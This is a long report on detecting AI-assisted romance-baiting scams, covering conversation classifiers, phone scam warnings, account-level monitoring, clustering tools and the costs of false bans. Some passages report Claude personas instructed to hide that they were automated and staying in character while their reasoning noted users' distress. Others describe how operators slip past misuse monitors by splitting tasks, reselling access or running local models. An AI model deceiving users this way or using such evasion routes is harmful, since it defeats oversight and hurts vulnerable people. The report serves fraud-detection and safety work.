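The researchers first trained EARS on 37,569 victim reports sorted into 18 scenarios, such as fake job offers and romance-baiting, and grouped the scenarios into six broader tactics. They then trained it on customer-service conversations. One part of EARS classifies each answer as irrelevant, background or evidence of a scam, and the system identifies a scenario only after evidence has appeared.

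EARS identified the right tactic in 84.4% of turns and the right scenario in 75.2%, compared with 72.1% and 54.2% for GPT-5.4 given five worked examples. At the first turn with evidence, EARS identified the right scenario only 56% to 58% of the time. One more answer from the customer raised this by 11 to 16 percentage points, so a follow-up question may be worth the short delay.

According to the paper's evaluation section, a security company generated the 1,115 conversations from real fraud calls to protect customers' privacy, though the abstract describes the conversations as real. The accuracy figures mainly measure how well EARS sorts scams into types. They don't show how often it would flag a customer making an honest transfer.

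EARS could help in week seven if the bank called Martin about the $60,000. But it can use only what he chooses to say, and if Lin had asked for secrecy, he might describe the investment as his own idea.

### Scam warnings on phones and in messaging apps

Several companies already offer conversation-level warnings to the public. Google Messages, a texting app on many Android phones, has a feature called Scam Detection, which is on by default. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, a model on the phone checks texts from people outside the user's contacts for suspicious patterns, and keeps checking after the first message. When it finds one, the app warns the user, who can dismiss the warning or report and block the sender.

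Google has since extended it to more than 20 countries. On some of the newest phones in the US, Canada and the UK, it uses a version of the company's Gemini model. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* says this model can better detect the "subtle conversational patterns" of romance-baiting.

WhatsApp's version, Scam Alert, is optional. WhatsApp began offering it in December 2026 in countries where English is widely spoken. The phone downloads a model trained on conversations that users have reported and uses it to check messages from non-contacts (Meta, 2026). The alert pauses the chat and shows where the sender appears to be writing from (Williams, 2026, *WhatsApp rolls out optional on-device Scam Alert to flag suspected scams*). The sender can't see the alert.

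According to Malwarebytes' *Meta boosts scam protection on WhatsApp and Messenger* (2025), Facebook Messenger runs a check on the user's device that flags suspicious messages from unknown accounts. The user can then choose to send those messages to an AI system in the cloud for further review.

All of these features would have trouble detecting a campaign like Lin's. Google Messages could scan only the first five days of messages, before the conversation moved to another app. If that app were WhatsApp, Scam Alert would not have the earlier wrong-number text to analyze. Martin would probably save Lin's number within days, and both Google's and WhatsApp's features are designed for messages from non-contacts. He could also mark the chat as trusted after an early warning, and Scam Alert would then never flag it again, even when the investment pitch arrived in week six.

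Little public evidence shows how accurate these warnings are. Google's announcements give no recall or false positive rate, and *Use Scam Detection*, its help page for the version that monitors phone calls, says only that the feature is "not 100% accurate". Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek (2025), in *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe*, report a Google survey in which Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts in the past week. The survey doesn't measure Scam Detection, and its result could reflect spam filters or differences between the two groups. In their example of a warning, a stranger offers a cryptocurrency investment with guaranteed returns in a single text, which is much easier to detect than a slow campaign.

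Meta plans to judge its false alarms partly by counting how often users trust or block a sender after a warning. This count could be misleading for slow campaigns. If Martin marked Lin as trusted in week three, Meta would count a correct warning as a mistake. The count also wouldn't include campaigns that never triggered a warning. More usefully, Meta says it publishes the model, so outside researchers can test it on their own conversations.

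An accurate warning helps only if the user acts on it. Adnan and colleagues showed 45 people conversations along with their system's verdicts. After a scam warning, participants chose a safe action 86.7% of the time. When they disagreed with the warning, they chose a safe action 66.7% of the time and would have continued the conversation 21.2% of the time. The participants were judging strangers' chats, whereas someone in Martin's position would have to accept that a close friend was a fraud.

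### A test that would settle the question

Researchers lack a collection of messages from long, honest relationships that began between strangers online. It should include couples who met on dating sites, friends who met through games or wrong numbers, and people who discussed investments along the way. Couples who have since met in person could donate their first three months of messages, if both partners consent. A collection of only successful couples would be biased, so it should also include matches that faded out and long-distance relationships in which the partners have not met yet.

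The campaigns should come from the same apps as the honest relationships, be in the same languages, and be about as long. They should consist of actual messages rather than victims' recollections, and some should come from chatbots. A detector would read each chat in order, with no access to later messages. Researchers could score it by the share of campaigns it flagged before the first guided deposit and the share of honest relationships it ever flagged. A second version could cut off every campaign before the first mention of investing, to measure detection during trust-building alone.

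The collection of honest relationships would have to be large. If a detector raised no false alarms on 300 of them, its actual false positive rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 relationships with no false alarms. When users mark a flagged chat as trusted, WhatsApp invites them to share the last five messages they received. These could supply many short examples but no complete courtships.

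A smaller study could already test the most striking result by running the summary system, unchanged, on a few hundred long, honest chats between people who met online. The system's early alarms on LoveFraud02 would be impressive if it flagged almost none of these chats, but if it also flagged many of them by message 6, those alarms would mostly reflect a tendency to flag chats between strangers.

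## Detection across a whole account and linked accounts

Lin's chat with Martin could pass for an honest friendship until week five, but few honest people court twenty strangers at once under one name. Account-level monitoring looks for this kind of evidence across everything that one account or a group of linked accounts does, so it can succeed even when a conversation perfectly mimics an honest one. Model providers have banned several scam networks since early 2025 after examining their accounts as a group. The providers describe in detail what the networks did, but rarely explain how they first noticed them.

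### Signals that appear only across conversations

The simplest signal is one persona used on many targets. The worker playing Lin has to translate the same stories about a divorce and an uncle for twenty people, and the translation app's maker could find the repetition in the text. The signal is weaker for a model provider, because novelists and companion apps also reuse characters, and the provider can't always tell whether real people receive the messages.

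In some frauds, one writer plays many people. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a network that texted Americans invitations to WhatsApp groups about investing. Anyone who joined would see half a dozen accounts discussing trades, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying experience. OpenAI could see that the accounts shared one writer because the scammers had translated the whole discussion from Chinese in a single block.

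Translating messages in both directions, as the romance-baiting network that OpenAI banned in early 2025 did, suggests that the user is in a live conversation. Couples who don't share a language also do this, so the clue matters only when one account holds many such conversations with different people.

A user who pastes in a scammer's messages may be the scammer's target. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. One pasted chat with the question "Is this a scam?" suggests someone like Martin or a worried relative, while twenty pasted chats with requests for an affectionate reply suggest the scam worker.

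Scam compounds produce office paperwork, which can reveal more than their chats. A centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to organise schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. Another network used it to write status reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned and the sum they hoped to extract. A sales team might keep a similar list of customers, so the list alone is weak evidence, but it becomes strong evidence when the same account also writes love letters to the people on it. None of this paperwork reaches Martin's phone or the messaging platform, so only the provider or a deployer could see it, and only if the workers also use the chatbot for office work.

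A shared bank card, device or internet address suggests that one operator runs several accounts, but two investigations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) show how this inference can fail. In one, some of the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used to copy Claude's abilities also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, because all three bought access from the same resellers. In the other, Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group building software for attack drones, but eight of them showed only ordinary freelance work. A shared connection is therefore a reason to investigate an account, but the evidence of fraud has to come from the account's own activity.

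Regular working hours can also help link accounts. If Lin claims to live in Seattle but writes only during Cambodian office hours, and thirty other accounts write during the same hours, the persona is probably false and the accounts may share an employer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) mentions activity during Chinese business hours as a clue, though that case involved deceptive emails to US officials and analysts, not a romance scam. An honest company in the same time zone would show the same pattern, and the signal disappears once software sends the messages around the clock.

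### What gave the published campaigns away

In the largest published case, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001, a China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at people in the US. It advertised the apps as fully human, but Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles that users saw. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people in roughly 2.36 million messages, averaging at most about 94 messages per person, or fewer than seven a day. If each person talked to only one persona, the average persona had about five correspondents, no more than a popular genuine user might have. The activity looks abnormal only when someone adds it up across the whole operation.

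Each conversation used up a quota, which users refilled by buying coins. The remaining profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. Another company's model suggested three replies at a time for these workers to choose from. The workers' live calls made the app seem genuine, while the Claude personas had instructions to deflect requests for calls or photos.

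The instructions also told the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to move through a fixed series of conversational stages. Anthropic nonetheless judged that the instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. It concluded that no exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. Much the same instructions could suit an app whose customers know they are talking to software, so the fraud lay mainly in what the studio told its customers.

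In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the harm while its reply stayed in character. A monitor that read the reasoning might have caught these cases, but they were too rare for anyone to have recognised the whole network from them.

Anthropic does not say what first exposed the studio. Its app development or its accounts may have drawn attention before the chats did. The studio had used Claude to build the apps, and Anthropic describes developer documents for a screen that appeared only while an app store was reviewing the app. The code also used different names in each app so that the stores' similarity checks would not link them. Most of the studio's accounts came from Chinese reseller networks, and Anthropic often shuts down such accounts for account abuse, whatever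 their users write. Anthropic also does not say how long the apps had run before April or how much their users had paid.

The case OpenAI named Date Bait, published in February 2026, was much more blatant. A network very likely in Cambodia advertised a fake dating agency to young men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where human workers used ChatGPT and automated replies to continue the conversation. The receptionist later handed each man to a "mentor", much as junior workers hand victims to senior staff in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied. The mentor demanded growing payments for "missions", such as a hotel deposit, and then one large sum the workers called the "kill".

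Workers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target an estimated kill value. They also used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and to track the performance of departments with names such as "Reception Team". A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Together, these details would leave a human investigator in little doubt that these users were running scams, but OpenAI does not say which of them, if any, first drew its attention. Because its main evidence is what the scammers typed, OpenAI could not verify their apparent claims to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day.

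A tip from WhatsApp started the investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026). The tip led to a network that was probably working in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams and also posed as the police. Its accounts held records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, so the people typing may have been victims themselves. OpenAI does not say what WhatsApp had noticed. Since WhatsApp cannot read encrypted chats, the tip was probably based on users' reports or the accounts' behaviour.

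In 2025, a tip from an independent researcher also led Anthropic to a Telegram bot, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The bot offered romance scammers several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. It had more than 10,000 monthly users. Anthropic doesn't give the number of victims, and a single user might have been writing to dozens of people.

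Two of these four investigations began with a tip from outside, and the companies don't say what started the other two. The companies also chose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel rather than typical. More importantly, every published network is one that somebody caught. A group that used a chatbot only for translation and kept its victim lists in a spreadsheet would leave a provider much less to find. The cases show which signals can confirm a campaign, but they can't be used to measure recall, which also depends on the campaigns nobody found. The companies also don't publish how many innocent accounts their investigators examined.

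### Summarising and clustering conversations

No team of investigators could read millions of conversations in search of such patterns. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to do part of this work with AI models. It has four steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
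2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then groups similar summaries into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad categories to narrow ones, for analysts to browse.

Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 synthetic chats, it recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. The test measured how well Clio sorts chats by topic, not whether it can tell a scammer from a suitor who asks for the same translation.

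To protect privacy, an ordinary Clio run discards clusters with few conversations or few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio's summaries, gives a minimum of 50 chats as an example. That threshold would remove a cluster made up of Lin's twenty chats. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore runs Clio without these thresholds, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts.

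In one such investigation, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated operation. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexual role-play. The company also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio compares meaning rather than exact wording, it caught several formats that a simple text search would have missed. Romance-baiting might leave a similar trace, such as hundreds of accounts that each use a young female persona with a relative in finance.

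Lin's translations would be harder to pick out. Many honest couples translate affectionate messages, so twenty more such chats would probably not stand out in the same cluster. Clustering works best when a campaign's requests are numerous and unusual. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. But Anthropic later credited Clio with finding one Russian-speaking malware developer, so it can sometimes lead to a lone offender.

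Clio also showed that Anthropic's other safeguards often failed to flag sexually explicit text when the user had asked only for a translation. A similar weakness for fraud would help scam workers, since much of their chatbot use is translation. Splitting a harmful task into innocuous requests can also defeat monitors that see every request. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitoring set-ups on such tasks, and all of them were poor at locating the point where the harm began.

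A cluster can also include innocent users who happened to make a similar request. Tamkin and colleagues treat each cluster as a lead for human review and report that Anthropic does not ban accounts based on clusters alone.

### Adding up scores for each user

Another method keeps a running record of how risky each user's messages look. Roblox, a gaming platform with more than 111 million daily users, does this with a system called Sentinel, which looks for signs that someone is grooming a child. Sentinel can read the messages because, as TechSpot notes, Roblox chats have no end-to-end encryption.

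Roblox (2025) explains that Sentinel compares each message with two collections of examples, one from users with long, clean records and the other made up of about 13,000 communications that the company removed for endangering children. Sentinel turns the message into an embedding and measures which collection it resembles more. InfoQ (2025) describes the score as the ratio of the two similarities. "Where are you from?" resembles the harmful collection, but one such message would not trigger a review.

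An average could hide a few dangerous messages among hundreds about the game. Sentinel instead measures skewness, which is high when a few scores lie far above the rest. For example, two users could both have an average risk score of 0.05. If the first user's 100 scores were spread evenly around 0.05, their skewness would be 0. If the second user had 95 messages that scored 0 and five that scored 1, their skewness would be about 4.1. Someone with 950 zeros and 50 ones would have the same skewness, so the measure doesn't penalise people for writing a lot.

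The same arithmetic shows why skewness can't be the only test. Skewness is 9.8 when one message in 100 is risky, more than twice its value for five, but it falls to 0 when half are risky. A scam worker's account may contain little except courtship, which could raise all its scores without skewing them. Roblox also flags users whose overall pattern closely resembles the harmful examples, which should catch some of these accounts.

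In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The company attributes 35% of the cases it detected in that period to this proactive approach. Trained analysts, typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts, examine the cases that Sentinel flags. According to InfoQ, the system favours recall over precision because it is used to pick candidates for investigation. Roblox's announcement does not give figures for recall or precision, and the number of missed cases cannot be worked out from the 35%, which is a share of detected cases.

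Other platforms can adapt Sentinel, which is free to use. ROOST, an organisation that supports open safety software, says teams can supply examples from their own platform. Version 2.0 also lets them test the system on their own labelled data and shows reviewers what caused a flag. A dating site would still face a harder problem than Roblox. "Where are you from?" is worrying in a children's game but routine on a date, so the collections of harmless and harmful examples would overlap far more. Sentinel also uses only a window of recent messages, so it could miss how a slow campaign began.

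### Screening dating profiles

A dating site can also look for fraud before anyone sends a message. Suarez-Tangil and colleagues developed a detector that combines a profile's demographic details, photos and self-description. It classified over 97% of profiles correctly, according to IEEE. It wrongly flagged about 1% of genuine profiles, which would mean 10,000 people on a site with a million genuine users. The researchers acknowledge the risk of flagging genuine users and expect that more sophisticated scammers may evade the system.

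Their results date from 2019. Chatbots have since made it easy to write a different, fluent self-description for every profile, so clues in the text are probably weaker now. Copied photos may be a better clue. In the network that OpenAI banned in early 2025, accounts on Facebook and X used pictures of the same American influencer, which could link them if the two platforms shared data. But the GTG-15001 studio generated its personas' pictures with an image-editing model, which could give every profile a different face.

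Profile screening would not have protected Martin, because Lin first reached him by text. It also fails when the site's owner creates the fake profiles. The app stores are the next check in that case, but the GTG-15001 studio designed its apps to deceive them.

### Sharing signals between companies

Each company sees only part of a campaign, so what one company finds can help another start its own investigation. After WhatsApp's tip, OpenAI passed further signals about the Poipet network to other companies and the authorities. In the GTG-15001 case, Anthropic told other AI companies how the studio had used their models. It also gave Apple and Google the identities of the publishers in their stores and explained how the apps evaded review. Finally, it published web domains, a network address, app identifiers and brand names so anyone could check their records for them.

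Companies can share identifiers like these without exchanging private chats, and can use them to stop an account before it does anything. In October 2024, Anthropic automatically banned two of four accounts that North Korean hackers had just created. The hackers had used internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to North Korea. The hackers abandoned the other two accounts and never sent a prompt from any of the four.

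Scammers can replace a domain or an address cheaply, though, so shared identifiers soon go out of date. Companies also tend to get them only after investigating a network, which may be too late for its current victims. Patterns of behaviour last longer but are harder to share. WhatsApp might know that someone is using Lin's phone number to court twenty people, while the translation app's maker might know the worker only by an email address. Unless the two records have something in common, neither company can tell that both concern the same person.

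Companies already share signals about accounts that may endanger children through Lantern, a project of the industry group Tech Coalition. Roblox says it is a founding member. Under a similar scheme for fraud, one platform could warn another when a scammer moves a victim there, but a mistaken signal could also spread a wrongful ban to other services.

### Which limits bind providers and which bind platforms

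Providers and platforms face different obstacles, so a fraudster who evades one may still be visible to the other.

| Obstacle | Model provider | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Resold access to a model | One account mixes many customers, or one campaign uses many accounts | Little effect |
| Deployer between user and provider | All the app's users may look like one customer | No effect |
| Replacement accounts | The fraudster can resume work at once | The fraudster must win back each victim |
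| Privately run model | The provider sees nothing | No effect |
| End-to-end encryption | No effect on text sent to the model | Only account data and users' reports remain |
| Move to another messaging app | Little effect | The first platform loses the conversation |

Resold access undermines the assumption that one account belongs to one operator. In a case that involved biology research, Anthropic traced a single account to a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A relay like this could hide twenty manipulative courtships among other customers' ordinary requests. Resellers can also split one campaign across several accounts, as when the GTG-15001 studio used them to rotate its access.

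An honest deployer can obscure a campaign by accident, as the translation app does in Martin's case. The app's maker could assign each user a random code and attach it to that user's requests, which would let the provider group them without learning any names. But a dishonest deployer could invent a new code for every message. If the deployer has a zero data retention agreement, the provider keeps no earlier requests to compare.

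Bans are often temporary. In May 2026, Anthropic shut down a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic detects signs of resale, it can require users to prove who they are and ban those who fail. This makes replacement accounts more expensive, but a worker can switch to a less strict provider. As a last resort, the compound can run a model on its own computers, which no provider can monitor. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

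A platform ban disrupts a romance scam more than a model provider's ban does, because Martin's trust is tied to Lin's account. The worker could switch models without Martin noticing, but would have to explain a message from an unfamiliar number. OpenAI reports that after WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups, the scammers behind them wrote messages that blamed the bans on a competitor's false reports. After talking to Lin every day for six weeks, Martin might well believe a similar excuse.

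## False accusations and what they cost

Adnan and colleagues built a summary-based detector that caught 98.4% of the scams in their main test and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the innocent conversations. If a messaging company ran it on everyone's chats, most of the people it flagged would be innocent, because honest conversations far outnumber manipulation campaigns. The harm to them would depend on whether the company responded with a warning, a ban or a call to the police.

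### A million conversations

Nobody knows what share of chats belong to slow manipulation campaigns, so the base rates here are assumptions. If the share is 1 in 1,000, a million conversations contain 1,000 campaigns, and the detector flags 984 of them. It also flags 2.7% of the 999,000 innocent conversations, or about 26,970. Precision is therefore 3.5%, or about 27 false flags for every correct one.

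| Assumed base rate | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 9,840 | 26,730 | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.7% | 984 | 26,973 | 3.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.7% | 98 | 26,997 | 0.36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.6% | 984 | 65,934 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 984 | 999 | 50% |

The 6.6% is the detector's false positive rate on innocent chats written to open like scams. The false positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of all flags to be correct, as the last row shows. The test was far too small to show whether any detector is that accurate. It included 150 innocent conversations, so the 95% confidence interval for the 2.7% false positive rate runs from 1.0% to 6.7%.

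A company can improve precision by checking fewer innocent chats. If it checked only messages from strangers, and this removed 90% of the innocent conversations but none of the campaigns, precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would rise from 3.5% to 27%. However, a patient fraudster soon stops being a stranger to the target, and the company would then stop checking their messages.

A second automated check would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, because both would analyze the same friendly messages. If their mistakes were independent, adding a second check with the same error rates would help a great deal, bringing the combined precision to 57%.

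Human review is slow, and people also find these conversations hard to judge. At ten minutes per case, reviewing the 27,957 flags would take about 4,660 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Adnan and colleagues asked 100 people to judge 12 conversations without the detector's help. They recognised the scams 73.5% of the time but cleared the innocent conversations only 49.5% of the time, counting "not sure" as a wrong answer. Trained reviewers may well do better.

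Published research gives companies little help in planning such a process. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 sources on using language models to detect or investigate fraud. None reported the cost per decision, or whether the models' scores were calibrated, meaning that cases scored at 90% turn out to be fraud 90% of the time.

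### Fifty conversations in one account

Account-level monitoring can make false accusations much more common or much rarer, depending on the rule. Suppose an innocent account has 50 conversations, each with a 2.7% chance of a false flag. If one flagged conversation is enough to flag the account, the detector will flag about 75% of innocent accounts. If the errors are independent, stricter rules reduce this quickly:

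| Flagged conversations required | Innocent accounts flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 1.1% |
| 7 | 0.04% |

The worker behind Lin is courting twenty people, so at 98.4% recall the detector should flag nearly all twenty chats. A rule that required seven flagged chats would easily catch him. If 1 in 1,000 accounts belonged to someone like him, about 73% of the flagged accounts would be running real campaigns.

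Real errors aren't independent, though, because the same people keep triggering them. Someone who writes romance fiction every day may have most of their sessions flagged. Suppose 2% of innocent accounts belong to people like this, whose conversations each have a 60% chance of a false flag, and the chance for everyone else is 1.5%. The average is still 2.7%, but the seven-flag rule now catches nearly all of that 2%, or about 20,000 people per million accounts. Precision falls from 73% to about 5%. Requiring 20 flags would barely help, because the fiction writers average 30. It would also let the worker escape if the detector missed even one of his chats.

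The overall false positive rate is a poor measure of how fairly an account-level rule treats people. A company would also need to know how the false positives are distributed across users and which kinds of innocent people the rule flags repeatedly.

### People who resemble fraudsters

Several groups of honest people write or receive the same messages as fraudsters. Reviewing the full conversation or the whole account sometimes clears them and sometimes makes them look more suspicious.

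| Innocent person | One conversation | Whole account |
|---|---|---|
| Partner who needs translation | Looks like a campaign until the couple meet or someone pitches an investment | Usually cleared, with one partner instead of twenty |
| Novelist | Often cleared by scenes, chapters and revisions | Suspicious if most sessions are romances |
| Companion-app user | Cleared if the records show that the user knows the partner is software | Hidden among the app's other customers at the model provider |
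| Dating coach | Looks like a campaign | Suspicious, with many recipients |
| Fraud researcher | Looks like a campaign | Very suspicious, with false personas and many targets |
| Victim asking for advice | Usually cleared by the question | Usually cleared, with one suitor |

Partners who live in different countries may also trigger signals unrelated to what they write. Facebook is testing alerts about suspicious friend requests, according to Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026). It looks for signs such as few mutual friends and a profile that lists a different country. Both signs also fit a recent immigrant or someone with a partner abroad. The dating app LOVOO closely monitors access from outside its target markets, according to its *Transparency Report 2025* (2026). Such rules may catch many fraudsters, but they would wrongly flag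 a disproportionate number of foreigners.

The main difference between a novelist's chats and a scam worker's is that the novelist usually invents both characters' lines, whereas the worker keeps pasting in replies from a real person. A provider could clear many writers by checking whether a chat contains such replies. It couldn't rely only on a user's claim to be writing a novel, since a fraudster can make the same claim.

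The dating coach is harder to clear because the replies come from real people. A coach might use one chatbot account to help ten clients write to forty matches. The clients' different life stories would count in the coach's favour, since Lin tells twenty people the same story. But this evidence is weak, because a scam team may run several personas. It would be better evidence if the clients kept arranging dates and reporting back on them.

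Account-level monitoring performs worst on fraud researchers. The Chatterbox team, with its invented personas and hundreds of conversations, could resemble a scam operation. Researchers could tell a model provider about their work in advance, but a dating site might still object. LOVOO, for example, prohibits fake profiles that deceive other members for any advantage, financial or not.

Accusing a victim would be the worst mistake. If Martin pasted Lin's messages into a chatbot and asked whether she was genuine, the pasted text would have been written by the fraudster. Such checks may well outnumber requests from scammers, so a filter that reacted only to the pasted text could flag more potential victims than fraudsters. A ban would cut Martin off just as he was starting to have doubts. The provider should be able to tell from his question that he isn't the fraudster, but it would have much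 less evidence if he instead asked for help writing an affectionate reply.

### When the person at the keyboard is also a victim

Even when a flag correctly identifies a scam campaign, it can lead to a false accusation against the person typing the messages. Many workers in scam compounds are trafficking victims, and that person may be one of them. In the network around Poipet that OpenAI shut down, users made job advertisements promising "chatters" flights, accommodation, meals and visas. In some conversations, users discussed whether people trafficked and forced to run scams could face criminal charges themselves. OpenAI says it can't determine the circumstances of any particular individual.

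Banning these accounts protects the people they target, and leaving them open would not free the workers. But a ban harms a worker who must meet a quota under threat of violence, and it might remove one of the few tools they could use to look for help. A company's report to the police could lead to the worker's rescue or arrest. Including any records of debts, fines or escape attempts in the report would give investigators a reason to treat the worker as a possible victim.

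Arrests are very few compared with account closures. In one joint operation with police forces, Meta disabled more than 150,000 accounts linked to scam centres and contributed to 21 arrests in Thailand. Meta didn't say in its announcement whether those arrested were managers or workers.

### What each response does to an innocent person

A mistaken warning may harm the person it accuses, even if it seems nearly harmless to the company that sends it because the recipient can dismiss it. If Lin were an honest woman who had texted the wrong number, Martin might stop replying, and she would never learn why or be able to appeal, because she wouldn't have seen the warning. The detector made most of its mistakes on wrong-number friendships.

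According to Meta, Messenger suggests blocking or reporting the other person only if an optional AI review finds a possible scam, although the user has already seen a first warning before the review.

A company can also slow an account down or require its owner to verify their identity. When LOVOO doubts that a member is genuine, its staff may disable the profile until the member completes a verification process. An honest member can lift this block without waiting for an appeal. But verification proves only who someone is, so a real person working for a scam group might pass. A fraudster also learns from the request that the account is under suspicion.

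Even a short block can do harm. On 3 August 2026, WhatsApp put multiple accounts "under review", which blocked every feature of the app, typically for up to 24 hours. One affected user wrote that "my work depends on WhatsApp" (The Pioneer, *Several WhatsApp users say their accounts 'put under review'*, 2026). A WhatsApp spokesperson said, "Sometimes we get this wrong" (The Hitavada, *Several WhatsApp users say accounts ‘put under review’*, 2026). The company didn't explain what had triggered the reviews (Hindustan Times, *WhatsApp reacts as multiple accounts, including in India, put under review*, 2026). The notice in the app mentioned only account activity and device information, so an innocent user had nothing specific to rebut.

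A banned user can lose years of contacts, messages or work. Companies can limit this damage without letting a fraudster back in. Anthropic, for example, still lets users banned from its consumer plans log in to export their data, according to its *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*.

A mistaken police report could be far worse, because the company can't stop an investigation once it has begun. LOVOO reports only a few kinds of case to Germany's federal police, such as child abuse images, terrorist threats and human trafficking. For other crimes, including fraud, it advises the person affected to go to the police, which leaves the decision to someone who knows more about what happened.

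These differences are the main argument for matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Lin's wrong-number text might justify a short note about a common scam, and her mention of the uncle in week five might justify a clearer warning. Once she starts guiding Martin's deposits in week six, the evidence might be strong enough to restrict her account. A company whose only response was a ban would have to choose between acting in week one on almost no evidence and doing nothing until Martin was depositing money.

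### What bans and appeals reveal about mistakes

None of the company figures on bans and appeals below isolates slow manipulation campaigns. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers violations of every kind, including the use of Claude from unsupported countries. LOVOO's figures cover all complaints about account bans and deletions. The WhatsApp figures in the table come from a monthly report on India described in Republic World's *WhatsApp’s Crackdown Intensifies*.

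| Company and period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |
| LOVOO, 2025 | – | 20,048 | 2,029 | 10.1% |
| WhatsApp in India, April 2026 | More than 5.4 million | 9,421 | At most 486 | At most 5.2% |

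The WhatsApp figure is an upper limit because the company acted on 486 accounts across complaints of all kinds. It is unclear whether the 9,421 appeals include reviews that users request inside the app. According to Sakshi Post's *WhatsApp's Big Crackdown! Over 44 Lakh Indian Accounts Banned* (2026), the company banned 4,429,500 Indian accounts in October, about 24% of them before any user had reported them, and received more than 34,000 complaints.

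Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. The company may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them.

Reversals set only a lower limit on the number of mistakes, since many wrongly banned users may open another account or switch to a competitor instead of appealing. Anthropic's 42,000 reversals amount to 0.37% of its bans in that period. If only one in ten wrongly banned users appealed, and all of them won, there would have been about 420,000 wrongful bans, or 3.7%. But many banned accounts may belong to resellers with no grounds for appeal, so the low appeal rate isn't evidence that wrongful bans are common.

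LOVOO reports a precision of 99.988% for its automated moderation, but its formula counts every action as correct unless the company reversed it on appeal. By the same method, Anthropic's bans in early 2026 would be 99.6% precise. Reviewing a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed, would give a better estimate.

Appeals succeed more often elsewhere. Platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users challenged through internal complaints, according to the European Commission. Those decisions cover all kinds of content, and a deleted post is usually easier to judge than a suspected long-term deception.

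Independent reviewers often can't judge account suspensions because platforms don't supply the content needed to check the decision. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, says in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that this happens in the vast majority of suspension cases. Across all types of cases where the centre could see the content, it sided with the user 59% of the time, according to DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. People who take a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than most.

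### Whether warnings change what people do

The best evidence on conversation-level warnings is weak. In the user study by Adnan and colleagues, participants chose a safe action after 86.7% of the scam warnings, but every participant saw the warnings, so there was no comparison group. In a separate survey of 100 people who had never used the system, 83% said they would pause and check when faced with pressure, secrecy or an urgent payment request. The two questions differed, but the similar answers suggest that many participants might have acted safely without the warnings, so the 86.7% can't be credited to them.

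In 69% of the cases where participants correctly recognised a scam, the detector had flagged it earlier. An early warning might therefore make some people suspicious sooner, at least when they are reading a stranger's chat.

Repeated warnings may also lose their effect. Adnan and colleagues mention this risk, known as warning fatigue, but didn't test it. At a precision of 3.5%, about 27 of every 28 warnings would be wrong, so people would have good reason to ignore them. A fraudster could exploit this by telling the victim in advance that the app warns everyone about new friends.

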